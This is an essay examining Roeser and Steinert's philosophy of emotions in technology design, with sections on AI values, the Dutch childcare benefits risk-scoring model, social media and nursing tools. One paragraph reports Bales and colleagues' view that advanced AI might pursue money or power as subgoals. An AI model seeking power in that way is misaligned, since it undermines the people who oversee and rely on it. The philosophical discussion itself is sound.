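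Roeser and Steinert use electric cars to illustrate a value conflict within one person. Someone who cares about the environment will welcome the low emissions. If she also cares about her own resources, the price will bother her, and if she cares about other people's well-being, the conditions in which workers mine the minerals for the car will bother her too. She might feel enthusiasm, annoyance and guilt about the same car.

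If the manufacturer asked only for her overall opinion on a scale from one to five, it would lose most of this. She might answer three, and so might someone who has no interest in cars. If it asked about each emotion, it would learn that a cheaper car would remove her annoyance but not reduce her guilt, and that it would need a different supplier to address the guilt. She and a neighbour who decides against the car might also discover that they share the same values but rank them differently.

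The number of emotions doesn't always match the number of values. Roeser and Steinert also mention vegetarian products that are good for the climate, though growing their ingredients damages the local environment. A shopper's mixed feelings about these could come entirely from her concern for the environment.

Roeser and Steinert also claim that emotions can indicate how much importance people give to each value, which would help designers rank them. This is less convincing. The buyer sees the price in front of her, while the mine is thousands of kilometres away, so her annoyance may be stronger than her guilt even if she thinks the miners matter more. Her emotions would be more useful for identifying the values than for weighing them. One approach the chapter describes is to set a minimum for each value and allow trade-offs only above it. The buyer could then accept a higher price up to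 a limit, but refuse any car that depends on forced labour.

### The proposed methods

Steinert and Roeser want researchers to adapt methods they already use. Value sensitive designers, for example, use envisioning cards, each with an activity such as imagining how a technology will affect people in a few years. The table shows what Steinert and Roeser would add and which of the four aspects they consider neglected each method should capture.

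| Method | What it would involve | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Envisioning cards | Participants also consider how emotions colour the future they imagine | Affective forecasts |
| Diaries | Participants note their emotions over a long period | Mixed emotions |
| Interviews | Interviewers ask about emotions that conflict with beliefs, and invite stories about a technology | Recalcitrant and mixed emotions |
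| Focus groups | Moderators listen for signs of ambivalence and encourage people to discuss it | Mixed emotions |
| Scenario exercises | Participants write a short essay on the emotions they expect to have | Affective forecasts and mixed emotions |
| Text analysis | Researchers study the vocabulary and exchanges in a group discussion | Collective emotions |

The cards and essays would make people aware that emotions influence their expectations, but people can be aware of this without knowing how to correct a forecast. Psychological research offers more specific help. Wilson and Gilbert report that football fans made more moderate predictions after thinking carefully about what else would demand their attention. Levine and colleagues' results suggest an even simpler step, asking people separately how they will feel about the technology and how they will feel in general. Steinert and Roeser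 also advise researchers to frame scenarios carefully, since framing influences forecasts.

Diaries also need care, because a diary that never mentions the technology could miss strong emotions about it. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday entries were no different from before, yet they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when the researchers asked about the attacks. Diaries are also better suited to pilot projects, since people can't keep a diary about a machine that nobody has built. In a pilot, researchers could compare the entries with essays that participants wrote beforehand to see how accurate their forecasts had been.

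Text analysis can show that people in a focus group use the same angry words, but an emotion is collective only if they also know that they share it. To find that out, researchers would have to look at how participants respond to one another, as well as count words.

### Adding them to emotional deliberation

Several of these ideas could become part of emotional deliberation, Roeser's proposal for public discussion of risk. In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) recommend that small groups meet at a round table and that, in larger groups, the chair put the audience's ideas on a screen. Experts should not sit on a stage above an anonymous audience. Participants should discuss their values and emotions openly and respond to one another, while experts supply scientific information where it helps. The organisers should explain what will happen to people's contributions,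 and the outcome must not be decided in advance.

When someone becomes emotional, the chair asks questions instead of telling the person to be rational. Roeser and Pesch suggest "What are you afraid of?" and "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" The chair can also ask whether participants understand the other group's point of view.

Roeser and Pesch use a debate in the Dutch city of Barendrecht, about a plan to store carbon dioxide there, as an example of what not to do. Two ministers told residents that their input didn't really matter because the decisions had already been made. The audience was furious, and the government eventually withdrew the plan. Roeser and Pesch think the residents were angry about the procedure as well as the risks.

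The procedure already partly dealt with recalcitrant emotions, since Roeser and Pesch advise chairs to ask what underlies an emotion that persists despite scientific evidence. In the 2020 article, Steinert and Roeser add that chairs should notice when predicted feelings affect a story and encourage people to elaborate on mixed emotions. If a resident of Barendrecht had said that he would never sleep again, the chair could have asked how often he expected to think about the gas and whether anything about the plan appealed to him. The chair would have to be tactful, because telling him that research shows people get over such things would dismiss him much as the ministers did.

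Steinert and Roeser test none of these methods and call for further research. Three years later, Roeser and Steinert wrote that more work was still needed on how to use emotional deliberation in policy making. Roeser's *Emotional Deliberation approach infographic* (2026) presents the approach as a tool for policy makers and people who chair participatory events. It covers content, process and example questions, but its description doesn't mention a trial.

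### Which institutions would help

In the symposium on Roeser's book, Steinert pointed out that collective anger has often fuelled hatred and violence, and that empathy can motivate cruelty. He thinks emotions do good only in the right conditions, and he asked Roeser which institutions and procedures would provide those conditions. He suggested, among other things, night schools and lessons in emotional sensitivity in the ordinary curriculum.

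Roeser answered that people can examine their emotions by noticing how they feel about those emotions, by deliberating with others and by engaging with art about technology. Steinert had doubted that art reliably makes people more compassionate. Roeser agreed that it can mislead or manipulate, and said that people need a setting where they can reflect critically on a work and hear different views of it. She also agreed about schools, but wants emotional education to run through the whole curriculum, including medicine, economics and technology, because all of these involve values.

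This is more about how people could improve their emotions than about which institutions would keep a frightened or angry public from doing harm. Roeser and Steinert's later chapter is more concrete. They suggest that social media platforms could give feedback to users who are typing a hurtful message, so that they reconsider before posting it. They also want technology companies to let engineers voice their unease, for instance when a cheaper design would be less safe for users. That would bring emotions into a decision long before any public meeting, provided engineers could speak up without fearing for their jobs.

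## What the argument means for AI

Steinert and Roeser do not discuss AI or robots in the 2020 article. They come closest when they remark that collective emotions play a crucial role on social media. Roeser turned to AI in later work, mostly with other co-authors.

In her 2021 conference lecture *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Roeser claimed that people need moral emotions to assess the risks of AI. She also claimed that humans "presumably by definition" outperform AI in ethical sensitivity and imagination, because these capacities depend on having a body and a place in the world. If this second claim is true by definition, no test could count against it, and we can learn little from it about how well a machine would do in practice. Maria Danielsen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, and Roeser argued for the second claim in *Why emotions and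 works of art are pertinent to the assessment* (2025), which is about AI's ethical risks.

### From needs to values to emotions

Danielsen and Roeser combine two philosophers' theories into a chain that runs from needs to values to emotions. Soran Reader defines needs as things a being must have or its existence is at risk, and holds that important human values come from them. For example, people need attachments to others, so they value trust. Martha Nussbaum regards emotions as judgements about things that matter to a person's flourishing but that the person doesn't fully control. Someone who grieves for a friend is responding to the loss of a relationship she valued. Danielsen and Roeser add that emotions involve the body and motivate people to act.

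An AI system isn't alive and has no body, so on this account it has no needs, which are the source of human values. Without those values, it can't have human emotions. Danielsen and Roeser conclude that AI can't genuinely reason according to moral values, although it might take over some reasoning about economic ones. When a decision affects human values, they want AI at most to support the human decision-makers, and never to replace them.

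Steinert and Roeser quote Nussbaum's argument that a being who can't die can't have the virtue of courage, since courage is a way of facing the risk of death. This is plausible for courage, but an immortal could still recognise that a firefighter was brave. Their own argument has a similar gap. It explains where human values come from, but to show that AI can't reason with those values, it must also show that nobody can grasp a value without having the need behind it.

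An obvious objection is that AI has needs too, such as data. Danielsen and Roeser reply that a car "needs" fuel only because people need to get around. They respond in more detail to a 2024 article by Bales and colleagues, who think that some advanced AI systems are likely to pursue goals. Such a system might seek money or power in order to reduce crime or prove a theorem. Danielsen and Roeser grant that these subgoals would play the same role for the system as needs do for humans, and that it might develop values from them. But they argue that those values would not be moral or concerned with flourishing, and that we would still have to understand the system's needs in terms of human goals.

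The claim is now that AI would have the wrong needs. That is a reason to worry about such a system, but it concedes that the system would have needs. It also matters little that people set the original goal. A farmer may have children because he wants help with the harvest, but the children's needs are still their own. The stronger part of the reply is that AI has no internal point of view, so nothing can go well or badly for it. Danielsen and Roeser assert this without defending it at length, and it is an open question for future systems.

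### Judging well and caring

Suppose an agency asks a language model whether to reclaim a year's benefits from a mother who forgot to sign a form. The model can answer that this would be far out of proportion to her mistake and that she might lose her home. The model has never needed a home, but it learned from the writing of people who have and who described what losing one is like. It could have learned the connection between homes and well-being from them, much as a colour-blind cook can learn from others which tomatoes are ripe.

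Roeser compares emotions with sight. Colour-blind people can know a lot about colours, though they depend on people who see them, and a model without emotions might similarly learn about values from people who have emotions. The comparison also suggests that a model might fail in new situations that nobody has yet described. A person who feels uneasy about an unfamiliar practice may notice a wrong before anyone has written about it.

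The 2025 argument also needs a stronger premise than Roeser defended in her 2020 reply to critics, where she called emotions important for moral knowledge but not necessary. If they aren't necessary, lacking emotions doesn't by itself prevent a machine from judging well. Damasio's patients are evidence that human brains need emotion for practical judgement, but a system that works differently might not.

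Researchers can test whether a given model judges well. They could give new cases to models and to experienced caseworkers, and have a panel assess the reasons without knowing who wrote them. They could also check that the answers change when the claimant's hardship changes, and stay the same when only her surname does. If a model passed, that would count against the claim that good moral judgement requires needs, but it would not show that the model cares about anyone. Failure would not show that Danielsen and Roeser are right, since poor training could explain it.

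Caring may still matter after the judgement is made. An official who feels compassion might reopen the mother's file without being asked, or risk her own job by complaining to a newspaper. The mother may also want an answer from someone who understands what she stands to lose. These are good reasons to keep people in charge of such decisions, even if the model gave better advice than most officials.

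### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Danielsen and Roeser's main example is a real case of this kind. In their account, the Dutch tax authorities built an AI system on racist assumptions. It placed families with dual citizenship and a non-Western background under extra scrutiny, and they had to repay enormous sums over tiny mistakes. Many families were ruined, marriages broke up and numerous children were taken into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

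The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the system, and its findings support part of this. It published them in July 2020 as *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. From 2013 the benefits office used a model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre. Staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model had selected them. A high score could delay a payment or lead to a request for documents.

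One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to the records, it was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax administration said it had been in use since 2013. Not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough on its own to make it high. The office removed the indicator when it stopped helping to predict errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using the indicator was discriminatory and unlawful, and later imposed fines of 2.75 million euros for this and other violations.

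Danielsen and Roeser are therefore right that the model discriminated, but wrong about dual citizens, whom it counted as Dutch. The office's staff, rather than the model, discriminated by unlawfully keeping records of second nationalities and by looking up applicants' nationalities when they investigated organised fraud.

The model also can't have caused most of what Danielsen and Roeser attribute to it. It selected applications for checking, but the ruinous harm came from what the office did to families afterwards. According to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), the office stopped benefits and demanded repayment from 2004 to 2019, sometimes because of a missing signature. That began nine years before the model existed. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021)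 describes racial profiling as "baked into the design" of the system. But its *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), an FAQ on the same research, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can be discriminatory in design and still account for a small share of the harm.

Politics explains more of it. The data protection authority reports that political choices had led the office to focus on fraud from 2011. A criminal gang reinforced that focus by registering people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collecting benefits in their names. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had failed to see their unjust treatment of citizens "in a hardened political and social climate", according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud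 Policy and Public Service Provision*. The inquiry also blamed giant newspaper headlines about fraud, and journalists and MPs who encouraged one another to demand tougher policy, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

Emotion may have been part of the problem. Anger at the gang was fitting, because its members had stolen public money. If that anger helped produce rules that punished parents for missing signatures, it had spread to people who had committed no offence. This is conjecture, since the inquiry's findings concern policy and the press, and nobody measured what the public felt.

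The scandal is weak evidence that AI fails because it lacks needs and emotions, since the ministers, judges and officials who let it happen had both. A rule that kept repayments in proportion to the mistake would have protected many families, whether a person or a machine applied it. Danielsen and Roeser argue more convincingly that a compassionate perspective could have alerted officials to the injustice. They recognise that the racist assumptions came from people, and want compassion and respect for human dignity to counteract racist emotions. This argument concerns the emotions of the people who design and run such systems.

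### Why human emotions matter in either case

Danielsen and Roeser also claim that people need emotions to assess the risks of AI, and this claim doesn't depend on what AI lacks. Even if a model judged benefit claims as wisely as the best official, the public would still have to decide whether it wanted a machine to do this, and a parent's indignation at receiving a score without reasons could show that she values an explanation. Conversely, if AI could never have values, it would not follow that people's emotions about it are reliable. The argument for consulting those emotions is the one Roeser had already made for nuclear power and other risky technologies.

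The 2020 article's distinction between a technology, its use and its introduction is useful for separating different complaints. One parent may be angry that the model took nationality into account. Another may accept the model but object to the size of the repayments, and a third may resent that nobody would look at her case. Removing the nationality indicator would address only the first complaint.

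Danielsen and Roeser recommend using art to bring out such emotions before a technology is in use. They discuss *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017), an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen. In the play, a scientist called Mx writes a reference article on the future of the eye with the help of a language model. She looks forward to "clear sight", when technology will form images directly in the brain and everyone will see everything the same way. Danielsen and Roeser think listeners may fear losing something essential to being human, and so discover how much their own point of view matters to them.

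They give their own interpretation of the play and report no audience reactions. Artists are also free to exaggerate, as Danielsen and Roeser point out. So a listener's fear can show what she values, but it is poor evidence of how likely such a future is or how she would feel living in it.

### When technology changes the emotions

Emotions are harder to use as evidence when the technology itself influences them. Roeser and Steinert raised this problem for social media in 2023. Platforms reward users for engaging with emotional content, and their AI promotes it. Roeser and Steinert think this favours unreflective emotions over compassion and may skew people's emotions and values. They conclude that a redesigned platform could support emotional deliberation, after considering the view that it works only when people meet in person.

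Suppose a company counts angry posts about its new chatbot on social media to find out what the public cares about. If the platform shows the angriest posts to the most people, and so encourages more of them, the count will exaggerate how many people are angry. The company could avoid this by surveying a random sample. But the platform may also have made its users angrier, and a random sample would include those users. They may even believe that everyone shares their anger when most people don't, and their anger would then only look like a collective emotion.

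The anger can still be fitting. If the chatbot passes on private conversations, users have reason to be angry, however they came to feel that way. But the platform makes the strength of their anger an unreliable guide to how much they value privacy.

*Technological mediation of emotional practices* (Bergamin and Roeser, 2025) is about a slower kind of influence that AI can have in health care. Nurses, doctors and patients gradually adjust their emotional responses to one another and to the equipment around them, which Bergamin and Roeser call emotional attunement. A new tool can disturb these habits and cause small frictions, or "emotional glitches". The idea goes back to the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that someone using a hammer hardly notices it until it breaks. Glitches likewise make people notice an influence they would otherwise overlook.

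Bergamin and Roeser illustrate this with imagined cases. In one, a nurse can tell from long experience when a patient with early dementia is restless. A new AI system flags him as likely to become agitated and recommends a sedative. She suspects he only needs a walk, but follows the recommendation. He stays calm, and she wonders whether the system prevented a crisis or deprived them of a moment of closeness. In another case, a man recovering from surgery says he feels fine, but a monitoring system detects that he slept badly. The nurse sits down with him and learns that he is in pain and didn't want to be a burden. Bergamin and Roeser leave open whether such changes are good or bad overall, and propose that researchers observe them in real wards.

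Researchers will have to work out what a glitch is evidence of. Bergamin and Roeser treat it as a sign that the technology is disrupting a moral practice. But one of their examples is a glucose monitor whose beeping worries patients until nurses explain it, and a clearer manual might remove that glitch. Researchers could also miss a disruption. If nurses no longer feel uneasy after a year, the system may have improved, or the nurses may have got used to a loss. Diaries that nurses keep from before the system arrives until after the novelty wears off could help researchers tell which.

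Both 2025 papers cite the 2020 article mainly as a warning that emotions can be biased or mistaken. Neither applies its account of recalcitrant, predicted, mixed or collective emotions to AI, although the nurse's unease about the sedative may well be recalcitrant. If she has come to believe that the system was right and still feels uneasy, her unease may be misplaced, or the system may have been wrong. The patient may also have been about to become agitated, but a walk would have been the better remedy. His calm doesn't settle the matter, because the sedative would probably have kept him calm in any case. An interviewer would have to ask the nurse what troubles her. If it is the prediction, the hospital should check the system's accuracy, but if it is the missed walk, the hospital may need to give its nurses more time.
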